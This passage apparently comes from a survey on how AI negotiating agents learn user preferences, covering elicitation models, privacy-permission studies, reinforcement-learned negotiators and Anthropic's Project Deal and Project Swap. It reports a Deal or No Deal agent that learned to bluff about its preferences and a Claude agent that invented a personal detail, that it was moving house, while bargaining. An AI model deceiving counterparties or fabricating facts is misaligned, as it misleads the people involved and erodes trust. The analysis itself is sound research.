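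The agent also has to track how the errors in its estimates are related. After the first rating, the two coefficients together roughly explain a rating of 0.9, so if one is higher than estimated, the other is probably lower. The model stores this relationship as a negative covariance, here about −0.013. Suppose the user now rates a deal with values of 0 and 1 at 0.30, when the agent predicted 0.55. The second coefficient falls from 0.55 to 0.36. The first rises from 0.60 to 0.68, even though the new deal has a value of zero on the first issue, because the agent now attributes more of the earlier high rating to that issue.

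Unlike the issue weights used so far, these coefficients don't have to add up to 1. After the first rating, they add up to 1.15. If the agent had required them to add up to 1 from the start, the same rating would have moved them to 0.60 and 0.40, so the second coefficient would have fallen instead of rising. The update therefore depends on the form of the agent's utility function as well as on the rating.

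### From ratings to comparisons

Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag apply the same principle to comparisons. They note in *Preference Learning in Automated Negotiation Using Gaussian Uncertainty Models* (2019) that people are more consistent over time when they compare deals than when they put numbers on them.

Their model is a Gaussian process, which has an estimate for every deal and a covariance for every pair of deals. The covariance determines how far evidence about one deal shifts the estimate for the other. The model has no issue weights, and unlike a weighted sum, it can represent dependence between issues. But the designer has to decide at the start which deals are likely to be similar in value.

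If the user prefers deal v to deal u, the agent changes its estimate for each deal x by

B × (k(x, v) − k(x, u))

where k is the covariance between two deals. B is positive. It is large if the answer surprises the agent and close to zero if the agent expected it. Deals similar to v go up, and deals similar to u go down. The user can also answer that she has no preference, and the agent then moves its estimates for the two deals closer together. A further setting controls how reliable the agent assumes her answers to be.

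Leahu and colleagues tested the model on a simulated negotiation over ten items arranged in a row, as shades of a colour might be. They set the covariance at 0.5 for an item with itself, 0.3 for neighbours, 0.2 for items two places apart, 0.1 for items three places apart and zero beyond that. Suppose that the agent begins with no information and the user's first answer is that she prefers item 7 to item 2. The formula then gives these changes:

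| Item | Change in estimate | True utility to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2B | 1 |
| 1 | −0.3B | 2.5 |
| 2 | −0.5B | 4 |
| 3 | −0.3B | 9 |
| 4 | −0.1B | 7 |
| 5 | +0.1B | 6 |
| 6 | +0.3B | 8 |
| 7 | +0.5B | 10 |
| 8 | +0.3B | 5 |
| 9 | +0.2B | 2.5 |

One answer changes all ten estimates. Six move in the right direction, as the average true utility is 5.5, and four move in the wrong direction. Item 3 is the user's second favourite, but the agent now ranks it below item 9 because it assumes that item 3 is similar to item 2. Further answers can correct this mistake, but the agent's guesses about unseen deals are only as good as its assumptions about which deals are alike.

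To negotiate, the agent converts its estimates into utilities. It defines an item's utility as the number of items the user likes no better, including the item itself, and averages this over its uncertainty. A complete ranking would determine every utility exactly. However, this definition makes every step in the ranking equally large. A user who loves one item and finds the other nine about equally dull would get the same utilities as a user whose liking declines steadily down the ranking, so the agent could again misjudge which gambles are worth taking.

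When questions were free, the agent asked an average of ten, out of 45 possible pairs, and achieved an average utility of 7.66. With full knowledge of both sides' preferences, the same one-step strategy would have achieved 8. When each question reduced the final utility by 3%, the agent asked about two questions and scored 6.54 after the penalty. An agent that asked random questions scored 4.80 when questions were free and 3.97 with the penalty.

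The comparison with free questions is not entirely fair, because the random agent asked only four. The result with the 3% penalty is more convincing, since the random agent asked more than twice as many questions and still did much worse. But the simulated user always answered according to fixed preferences, so the experiment did not show whether the model works when answers are unreliable.

The model's flexibility also requires more computation. For the 7,203 deals in the energy scenario, it would need a table of almost 52 million covariances, whereas Tsimpoukis and colleagues' agent estimates 31 numbers.

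### An agent that bargains over personal data

*Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues, 2022) studies how an agent can learn from people's actual choices. The agent negotiates over access to five types of data on the user's phone: contacts, text messages, photos, browsing history and the list of installed apps. In return, a simulated service provider offers points worth money. The agent negotiates first and shows the user the result. She can accept it, or change what she shares and request a new quote, which costs her 10 points.

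Whenever the user accepts one offer over another, the agent infers that the accepted offer is worth at least as much to her as the other. In an earlier version by Baarslag and colleagues, the value of an offer is the reward minus a privacy cost for each type of data shared. Suppose a user turns down 28 points for her contacts and messages and accepts 15 points for her contacts alone. Since the privacy cost of sharing her contacts is the same in both offers, the agent infers that the privacy cost of sharing her messages is at least 13 points.

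Now suppose that in a later round she shares her messages for an extra 10 points. This implies a cost of at most 10, so no single number fits both choices. Filipczuk and colleagues found that real choices quickly produced contradictions like this. Their agent therefore looks for the weights that minimise the sum of the squared violations. Here, it would set the cost at 11.5 points, which violates each inequality by 1.5.

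Filipczuk and colleagues say the contradictions prevented them from using a linear solver like the one by Tsimpoukis and colleagues. That solver's slack variables would still give an answer, but not a very useful one here. Any cost from 10 to 13 points has the same total slack of 3, so linear programming gives no reason to choose a compromise. Squaring the violations does, because it penalizes one large violation more than two small ones with the same total.

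The researchers built two versions of the agent, both of which start from other people's choices:

- **The individual agent** starts with weights calculated from the choices of users who had no agent. After each round, it adds the user's own choices and recalculates. If her choices conflict with the other people's, hers take priority.
- **The type-based agent** has a fixed set of weights for each of three types of user: those who grant less than 33% of permissions, those who grant 33% to 66%, and those who grant more. It makes its first guess from a three-question survey about privacy attitudes. After each round, it only updates which type the user belongs to.

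Both versions resemble default-then-adjust, except that the default comes from data about other users and the agent makes the adjustments. The type-based agent has less to learn, but it cannot represent a user whose preferences fit none of the three types.

### What happened when people used it

The participants were 132 University of Southampton students, who used the system on their own phones. To make the choices feel real, the researchers told them that any data they shared would appear on a public website, and revealed afterwards that this was untrue. Participants earned £5 to £10, depending on their points.

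The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 33. One group could only accept or decline each offer as a whole. The second could negotiate manually, starting from randomly chosen settings. The other two could also negotiate manually, but started from an offer negotiated by the individual agent or the type-based agent. They did not know that an agent was involved. Each participant completed eight rounds. After each round, the app showed them samples of what they had shared and asked whether they were happy with or regretted sharing it.

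| Group | Settings left unchanged | Average effort rating (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Take it or leave it | – | 4.19 |
| Manual negotiation | 60.76% | 5.33 |
| Individual agent | 58.86% | 5.88 |
| Type-based agent | 65.23% | 3.55 |

Filipczuk and colleagues measure accuracy by how many of the five settings users left unchanged. The type-based agent did best, but it saved each user only about one change every four or five rounds compared with random settings.

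The individual agent did slightly worse than random settings on average, but it improved over time and was more accurate than the type-based agent in the seventh round. Filipczuk and colleagues suggest that an agent should rely on types at first and switch to individual data as that data accumulates. The result fits this suggestion, but one good round with 33 people is weak evidence for it.

Users of the type-based agent also reported the least effort, but ratings varied widely within each group, so the difference from the take-it-or-leave-it group could easily be due to chance.

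Being able to negotiate made the largest difference. Participants who could negotiate, with or without an agent, shared data more than 2.5 times as often as those in the take-it-or-leave-it group. An earlier pilot study by Baarslag, Alan and Gomer, in *Negotiation as an interaction mechanism for deciding app permissions*, found that users were more satisfied when they could negotiate.

Participants regretted about 16% of their decisions to share, with no significant difference between the groups. Filipczuk and colleagues consider this a positive result, but if people share 2.5 times as often and regret the same proportion, they also regret about 2.5 times as many disclosures. The points may have encouraged sharing, since the researchers acknowledge that participants might have treated the task as a game.

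### How people differ from simulated users

The simulated users in the energy and colour experiments had fixed preferences and reported them correctly. Real users in the permission studies contradicted themselves and differed from the simulated users in several other ways.

The agent's proposals influence the choices it learns from. Randomly chosen settings should match a user's wishes half the time, but users left about 60% of them unchanged. That gap of about ten percentage points is larger than the type-based agent's lead over random settings. In interviews after the 2017 study, some participants told Baarslag and colleagues that they had forgotten to change settings before accepting. Another participant had seen photos already selected alongside a high reward and concluded that photos were worth more. An agent that treats every unchanged setting as a preference will also learn from these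 oversights and misunderstandings.

Baarslag and colleagues also warn that an agent could become too good at predicting what its user will choose. If it only proposes what she has chosen before, she may never discover other things she would have liked. This "padded room effect", as they call it, did not appear in their experiment, where users with the agent requested slightly more quotes than those with random settings (223 compared with 194). But the experiment lasted only eight rounds, and the agent was far from perfectly accurate.

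People's stated attitudes may also not match their behaviour. Baarslag and colleagues found that the privacy survey poorly predicted what participants shared. In the first round, when the type-based agent relied on the survey alone, users kept 53% of its settings, compared with 55% of the random ones. The agent did better only once it could observe their choices. When the 2017 version assigned users to a type, it counted only data they had shared without regretting it.

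People also care about details that the model leaves out. Participants often regretted sharing a particular photo or contact, not photos or contacts in general. No set of five weights can represent this, however many choices the agent observes. Testing with a simulated user would never reveal the problem if the user's preferences came from the same kind of utility function the agent estimates.

More recently, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied permissions for agents built on language models in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people what data an AI assistant should be allowed to share in various imagined situations. They then predicted each person's decisions by combining a language model, which saw examples of that person's earlier decisions, with data from people who had made similar choices. The predictions were 85.1% accurate. Without any of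 the person's own decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%. This is better evidence than the Southampton study that other people's choices are a useful starting point and that a little individual data helps a lot.

The accuracy figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues' participants did not bargain and their own data was not at stake. Wu and colleagues also found that people often granted too much or too little access. An assistant trained to predict their decisions can score well by reproducing those mistakes.

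## Learning from the results of past deals

An agent can also learn from how its negotiations end. This takes no effort from the user, and every negotiation produces a result, even if it is no deal. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent tries different moves, receives a number called the reward at the end of each negotiation, and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to high rewards.

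In most of this research, the designers calculate the reward from a utility function they already have. The agent therefore learns from the results how to bargain better, but learns nothing about its user.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

An early example is *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook's AI lab, in which two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player privately sees what each item is worth to them, and the values of all the items add up to 10 points. The players chat in English, and then each reports who gets what. If the reports match, each player scores the value of the items they get, but if the reports differ or the players can't agree, both score zero.

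The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. The imitator wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had one copy of it practise against another copy that never changed. After each conversation, the learning copy made each word it had written more or less likely, according to

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the conversation, t is the word's position and γ is 0.95. If the agent usually scores 5 and this time scores 8, its last word gets a reward of +3 and a word 20 places earlier gets about +1.1. If the talks fail, the agent scores 0 and the same words get −5 and about −1.8.

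The update changes how the agent talks, but not its preferences. The game sets those by assigning new item values at the start of each round.

Lewis and colleagues also tested a look-ahead version, which simulated how the conversation might continue after each of several possible messages and sent the one with the best expected score. In the table, the agent's average score comes first and failed negotiations count as zero.

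| Agent | Against the imitator | Against people | Share of talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement and looking ahead | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Practice greatly improved the agent's results against the imitator, partly by teaching it the imitator's weaknesses. Against people, reinforcement alone lowered the agent's average score because more talks failed. The agent tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

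The researchers kept the practice partner fixed because the agents' messages drifted away from human language when both copies learned. Points alone give an agent no reason to keep writing like a person. The researchers also added a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement updates, but the trained agent still predicted human messages slightly less well than the imitator did.

The agent also learned to bluff. It sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to it so that it could concede them later. Anyone who inferred its preferences from those demands would have got them wrong.

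### The same design with larger models

More recent agents bargain far better, but their designers still supply the utility function. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to buy products from another language model. The buyer is given its budget but not the seller's cost. Its reward is 1 if it pays only the seller's cost, and 0 if it pays its whole budget or makes no deal. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

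On products it had not seen in training, the buyer's average reward rose from 0.013 to 0.766, and its deal rate rose from 73% to 92%. The best untrained model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, scored 0.402 on reward.

During training, the buyer first learned to open far below its budget, and sellers walked away. It then opened somewhat higher, and later went lower again once it had become better at persuading sellers. An observer who estimated the buyer's valuation from its opening offers would have concluded that it fell, rose and fell again, although the budgets came from the same data throughout.

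Agents can still learn habits that suit only some counterparties. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against two GPT models and tested them against two buyers not used in training, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained with unusually large updates, improved its average score, but mostly against the GPT buyer. Testing it only against GPT models would have overstated its skill.

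### Letting the user define success

The reward can contain information about the user if the user helps to define it. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tried this with the game of books, hats and balls. They described the desired negotiating style to GPT-3 through three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. During training, GPT-3 classified whether the agent had shown that style, based on how each negotiation had gone, and the agent received a reward of 1 if it had and 0 if it had not.

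The trained agents behaved as intended 80% of the time on average across four styles that the researchers had defined precisely. The figure was 84% for agents trained with the exact definition and 33% for agents whose reward came from a conventional classifier with the same three examples.

Agents with the "push-over" style always reached a deal and finished about three points behind their partner on average, while "competitive" agents finished about three points ahead but failed to agree 12% of the time. Push-over agents are poor negotiators by the game's scoring, but they may be right for a user who cares more about the relationship than the items, a preference the points don't measure.

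In a pilot study, ten people chose a style and labelled the examples themselves. They rated the agents trained on their labels 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the opposite labels. The opposite style is an easy baseline to beat, so the result shows that the labels had an effect but doesn't establish that the agents captured each person's finer preferences.

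The user also gives input only once, before training. If she explained her preferences badly, thousands of practice negotiations would make the agent better at carrying out the wrong instructions.

### A score based on people's judgements

Another option is to ask many people which deals they consider good and build a general score from their answers. Two papers by Oh, Aghazada and colleagues do this: *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) and *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026). They are versions of one project, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The formula and its weights are identical, but the score's name changed from HAMBA to MERIT and the set of test markets changed from BargainArena to AgoraBench. The later version also adds newer models and an experiment with further training.

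The score for a buyer is

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

- **CS, consumer surplus,** is how far the price falls below the most the buyer would pay, as a share of the gap between that maximum and the seller's cost.
- **NP, negotiation power,** is how far the price falls below the seller's first asking price, as a share of the gap between the asking price and the cost.
- **AR, acquisition ratio,** measures how similar the purchase is to the item the buyer wanted. It is 1 for the exact item.

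To find the weights, the researchers recruited 180 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of negotiations and chose the better one from the buyer's point of view. The researchers assumed that the probability of choosing the first negotiation is

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the weighted sum of the differences in CS, NP and AR between the two. This is a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. They found the weights that made the actual choices most likely and rescaled them to add up to 3.

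In one pair from the survey, a buyer with a $500 budget gets the same camera for either $500 or $450. The camera cost the seller $400, and the seller first asked for $550. At $500, CS is 0 and NP is 1/3, so the score is 1.40. At $450, CS is 1/2 and NP is 2/3, so the score is 2.20.

MERIT matched people's choices better than profit did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 compared with 0.68 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When two deals are for the same product, MERIT and profit both rank the cheaper one higher. Their rankings can differ only when the products differ, and in those cases people often prefer the item they wanted to a cheaper substitute.

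The weights average strangers' judgements about an imaginary buyer, so they are at best a default for an individual user, and the method has no step for adjusting them. MERIT also has no term for delivery, so it would rate a washing machine that arrives tomorrow the same as one that arrives in 11 days.

### How the agent uses the score

The researchers put the formula in the buyer's instructions as a private reward. The buyer guesses the seller's cost, works out how various deals would score, and aims for the highest score it can get without losing the deal. In one negotiation, the buyer first guessed a cost of $300. When the seller lowered the price by only $50, the buyer raised its guess to $350.

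This updates the opponent model. The weights in the formula stay the same however the negotiation goes, and the agent carries nothing over to the next one, so "feedback" here means a score the agent calculates as it bargains.

The comparison agents reasoned before each move but did not have the formula.

| Buyers | Products on offer | MERIT without the formula | MERIT with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
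| Five older models | One | 1.160 | 1.576 |
| Five older models | Several | 1.360 | 1.576 |
| Six newer models | One | 1.582 | 1.747 |
| Six newer models | Several | 1.541 | 1.789 |

The gains are consistent, but the researchers graded the buyers with the same formula they had told them to maximise. As a further check, they had another language model compare negotiations with and without the formula, all between a GPT-4o buyer and a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. It usually chose the ones with the formula, but its choices are not a substitute for asking users.

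For some of the older models, the improvement came almost entirely from closing more deals. With one product on offer, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 1.143 to 1.450 and its deal rate from 73% to 97%. A failed negotiation scores zero, so dividing the score by the deal rate gives the average score for a closed deal, which fell from 1.57 to 1.49. The newer models already closed about 96% of their one-product negotiations without the formula, and their gains came from better terms.

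The human preferences in the formula may also have mattered less than the instruction to think about the seller. In the 2025 version, Oh and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider the seller's likely cost and flexibility but did not give it the formula. Its score with one product rose from 1.120 to 1.636, slightly above the 1.606 it reached with the formula.

In the 2026 version, Oh and colleagues also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people in the survey had preferred. Its score rose from 0.986 to 1.459 when several products were on offer, but barely changed when there was only one. This change is more lasting because it alters the model itself, but it moves every user's agent towards the same general taste.

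### What is a failed negotiation worth?

In the camera example, $500 is the most the buyer is willing to pay, so buying at that price leaves it no better off than walking away. Yet MERIT scores that deal 1.40 and a failed negotiation zero. The survey compared purchases only with other purchases, so the zero is the researchers' assumption. This gap in scores gives the agent a strong reason to close a deal.

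This can change which deal an agent pursues. Suppose Nadia's agent has time to propose only one of two deals for her washing machine. Deal A costs about $667, with delivery in one day. Deal B costs $400, with delivery in about nine and a half days. Her weights are still 0.3 for price and 0.7 for delivery, and walking away is worth 0.2 to her.

| | Deal A | Deal B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of price | 1/3 | 1 |
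| Value of delivery | 1 | 1/7 |
| Utility to Nadia | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the seller accepts | 40% | 90% |
| Average result for Nadia (no deal = 0.2) | **0.44** | 0.38 |
| Average reward if only closing counts | 0.40 | **0.90** |
| Average reward if no deal counts as 0 | 0.32 | **0.36** |
| Average reward if no deal counts as −0.3 | 0.14 | **0.33** |

Deal A is the better proposal for Nadia. An agent rewarded just for closing a deal and an agent that has her weights exactly right but values a failed negotiation at zero both propose deal B. In this example, the agent proposes deal A only if it values a failed negotiation at more than 0.08.

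A reward of zero for no deal is sometimes correct. In the experiments by Lewis et al. and Liu et al., walking away was worth zero to the agent. Tabacof and Joglekar set the reward for no deal at −0.3, below the 0 for the worst possible contract. That penalty is appropriate for a seller with no alternative to the deal, but not for a user who can go to another shop or use a launderette instead of buying.

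There is some evidence that such rewards make agents too eager to agree. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues first trained models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus (the total gain from trade) but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the deal rate back up, but the models lost some of the surplus they had gained. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting.

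The deal rate is also a poor measure of how well an agent serves its user. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in price negotiations against a simulated counterparty. The models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals captured between 52% and 69% of the surplus. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate but captured the smallest share of the surplus in this group.

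### Mistaking the seller's preferences for the user's

The agent has chosen the wrong deal. If it also treats closed deals as evidence of what Nadia wants, it will do more lasting damage.

Suppose Nadia keeps the agent for later purchases that involve the same choice, and it starts with the correct price weight of 0.3. The agent is rewarded for closing deals, so it proposes deal B each time. Whenever deal B closes, it takes this as evidence that she cares about price and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 1. The first closed deal raises the estimate to 0.37. After eight, the estimate is 0.70, and the agent has reversed her two weights.

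Correcting the reward at that point would not correct the agent's behaviour. Once its estimate of the price weight exceeds about 0.36, deal B looks like the better proposal even if the agent aims for the highest utility and assigns a utility of 0.2 to reaching no deal. The estimate passes this threshold after the first closed deal. From then on, the agent has no reason to propose deal A, so no closed deal will contradict its estimate.

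An agent that bargains perfectly would produce misleading records too. If it has time for two proposals, its best plan is to propose deal A and then, if the seller refuses, deal B. If the first refusal doesn't affect the second answer, the agent closes deal A 40% of the time and deal B 54% of the time. Deal B is the more common result, even though Nadia values deal A twice as much and the agent always proposes it first.

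When the agent handles a purchase alone, its proposals depend on its own estimate of the user's weights, and the seller's answers depend on the seller's interests. Her actual weights affect neither, so the same series of closed deals is just as likely if her price weight is 0.3 as if it is 0.7. The deals therefore should not change the agent's estimate.

The terms of a deal also depend on details of the bargaining unrelated to either side's preferences. Cosentino and colleagues found that agreements between language models depended heavily on the opening offers, more than on the preference weights the models were supposed to represent. In an experiment by Oh and colleagues, a seller opened at either $550 or $520 for the same camera, and all three buyer models paid less on average after the lower opening price. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average fell from about $445 to $432. An agent that inferred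 preferences from those prices would wrongly conclude that the buyer's preferences had changed.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

After a run of slow, cheap deals, Nadia may care mostly about price, or sellers may simply accept those deals more readily. More closed deals won't settle the question, but three other kinds of data would help:

- **Refused proposals.** If the agent records every proposal, it can see that sellers accept deal B far more often than deal A. That would be enough to explain the run without any assumption about Nadia. If it keeps only the closed deals, it loses this information.
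- **The agent's estimates at the time.** For each proposal, the agent can store the utility it expected for Nadia, the chance of acceptance and the value it gave to a refusal. A designer can then check whether it switched to deal B because of the sellers, the deadline or a change in the user model.
- **A choice by Nadia with both deals available.** She prefers deal A if her price weight is below about 0.56 and deal B if it is higher. One truthful answer would therefore rule out either 0.3 or 0.7.

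The first two can show that the agent has no reason to change its user model, but only the third is direct evidence of her weights. The agent should make clear that she can have either deal, or ask her to imagine that she can. Otherwise she might choose deal B because she expects the seller to refuse deal A, and her answer, like the closed deals, would mix what she prefers with what the seller will accept. Her reaction to a finished purchase can also help.

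## Two marketplaces where Claude agents traded for real people

A user's reaction to a purchase can help her agent only if she can tell a good deal from a poor one. Two experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, provide some evidence on whether users can. In both, Claude interviewed employees for a few minutes, and agents then traded the employees' belongings for them. The experiments also show how much an agent can learn about its user from one short conversation.

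### Project Deal

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a classifieds marketplace in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions.

The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They took turns in random order and could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They could not check anything with their users, and Anthropic says this is not how it thinks agents should work in the real world.

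Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, but they learned which one only after a survey about all four. In that market, which had more than 500 listed items, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

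A participant's agents all worked from the same interview, whichever model they ran on, so if Opus got better results than Haiku, the reason was how it used the information.

### What a weaker agent cost its user

Opus got better results than Haiku. The table shows Anthropic's estimates of the difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

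| Measure | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Each of the two price differences is about a fifth of the median price, which was $12. The gap was much larger for some items. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several buyers bid the price up. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer.

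Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimates for buyers of the same item, so much of it probably reflects differences in what the agents were trading. Even the smaller estimates may be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

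### What the users noticed

Users' judgements barely differed between the two models. Users rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. These averages could include unfair deals, since a 2 and a 6 also average 4, but the satisfaction ratings showed no clear difference either.

Participants also ranked the four markets by everything their agent had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the market where they had Opus and 11 preferred the one where they had Haiku. If people had no preference between the models on average, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

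Anthropic concludes that participants did not notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, especially as the survey showed them all four results side by side, which real users would never see. But the data are also consistent with participants noticing a little. If 70% of people truly preferred the results they got with Opus, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. The satisfaction ratings are also compatible with a true advantage for Opus of up to 0.7 points.

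Some users may also have noticed the prices and not cared. Participants made an average of 5.4 deals each in the real market, so a difference of about $2.50 per deal adds up to roughly $14. Someone who wanted to clear out a cupboard might gladly give that up. One participant asked for an agent that came across as nice and "not a haggler", because the other traders were coworkers. That person may have reasonably accepted a low price to get along with colleagues. The researchers judged deals by price, which may matter little to a given user.

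### Why satisfaction ratings would not have corrected the agents

If Anthropic is right that the users didn't notice, an agent that learned from their ratings would have no reason to change. If it expected the ratings it would get with Opus and had a gain of 0.2, the average gap of 0.22 points would move its estimate by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. If it had always run on Haiku, there would be no gap on average, because its predictions would come from ratings of its own deals.

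More ratings would help only slowly. If a user's ratings also varied by about one point from deal to deal for unrelated reasons, she would have to rate more than 300 deals by each model to reliably detect a true difference of 0.22 points. At 5.4 deals per market, that would take about 60 markets with each model.

The problem would remain even if the user rated every deal perfectly. Suppose Nadia's agent buys the washing machine for $700 with delivery in two days, when a better negotiator would have paid $620 for the same delivery date. The agent has her weights right, so it predicts a utility of 0.705. She is pleased to have the machine so soon, and her rating also corresponds to 0.705. The rating correctly confirms the agent's user model, but it doesn't show that she could have had a deal worth 0.765, because she didn't know about that deal when she rated the one she got.

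To find such a loss, the agent needs a comparison from outside the deal, such as what other buyers paid for the same machine. Project Deal provided one by running the same market several times, but the comparison would only show that the agent had done badly. A low price for the ruby could come from weak bargaining or from an error in the user model, such as a belief that the seller wanted a quick sale. In Project Deal, the shared interviews make weak bargaining the likelier explanation, but an agent that sees only a disappointing price can't tell which it was.

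### A second snowboard

The interviews also left out information that skilled bargaining could not make up for. When participants met to exchange their goods, one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic notes that a person probably would not have made this purchase, but finds it uncanny that Claude had modeled someone's preferences so accurately.

The agent understood his taste but misjudged what the purchase was worth to him. A utility function that assigns each item a fixed value can't represent the fact that a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. One question, such as "Do you already have a snowboard?", would have caught the mistake.

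Such a question can easily be worth asking. Suppose the snowboard costs $60 and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance the user has no use for it. Asking would save him $60 one time in ten, so the question is worth $6 on average, or half the median price of an item in the market. However, an agent has to recognise that it doesn't know something before it can ask. If it had never considered that its user might already own a snowboard, it would value the question at zero.

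His reaction could also mislead an agent that learned from it. If he returned the board or gave the deal one star, the agent might conclude that he doesn't like snowboarding, which would make its model of him less accurate than it was before the purchase.

Two other trades would be just as misleading in an agent's records. One participant, Mikaela, had told her agent it could buy a gift for itself for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. An agent that later looked through her purchases without seeing this instruction would infer that she liked ping-pong. In a negotiation over a day out with an employee's dog, an agent wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic treats this as an invented detail and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. An agent that builds its user model partly from old conversations could mistake its own inventions,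 such as this move, for facts about its user.

### Project Swap

In Project Deal, the researchers could measure prices but had no separate record of how much each person wanted each item. They collected one for a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, for a total of 201, according to Colliander's article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) in the Swedish business publication Realtid. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agent then pitched books to other people's agents and haggled with them on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

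Participants also ranked ten books by how interesting they found them. The researchers compared this ranking with the agent's ranking of the same books, one pair at a time. If the person and the agent both rank a crime novel above a biography, for example, the two rankings match on that pair.

The rankings matched on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right. Random guessing would get 22 or 23 right, so the chat improved on guessing by about five pairs, out of a possible 22 or so.

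For any one person, this is weak evidence that the agent has understood them, because about one random ranking in five would do as well, but luck is not a plausible explanation across some 200 people. Shared taste could still explain part of the result. If most participants liked the same few books, an agent that ranked the ten by general popularity would score above 50% without learning anything about its user.

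The 61% agreement also indicates roughly how well an agent could choose a book for its user. If people's liking for books and the agent's errors both follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between the agent's estimates and the user's real preferences. An agent free to take any of the ten books would then pick, on average, roughly the user's fourth favourite, compared with between fifth and sixth for a random pick.

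Direct questions could produce a far more accurate ranking of these ten books. An agent that asks its user to compare two books at a time can rank all ten with at most 22 questions. But the agent might learn little about other books from the answers, while a remark such as "I like long novels about families" helps it judge books it has not yet seen.

### Missing information or poor trading

A participant could end up with a disappointing book because their agent traded poorly or because it had a poor model of their preferences. The participants' rankings help to separate the two causes. Trading was the problem if the agent failed to get a book it had ranked highly, while the user model was the problem if the agent got that book but the user had ranked it near the bottom.

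Anthropic reports that the agents traded well once they were on the trading floor, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that two agents swap books because each believes that its user will prefer the other book. If each belief has a 61% chance of being right, independently of the other, the possible results are:

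| Result of the swap | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both users get a book they like better | 37% |
| One user gains and the other loses | 48% |
| Both users get a book they like less | 15% |

Both agents acted correctly on their estimates, but the swap benefits both users only slightly more than a third of the time. Better bargaining would not change this, but if the agents were right about 80% of pairs, both users would gain 64% of the time.

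The real results were probably better than this. An agent is likely to be more accurate when two books seem very different to it, and it can choose to swap only then. A user who brought in a book she had finished with may also prefer almost anything to it. Even so, both agents would record every swap as an improvement, including those that left their users worse off.

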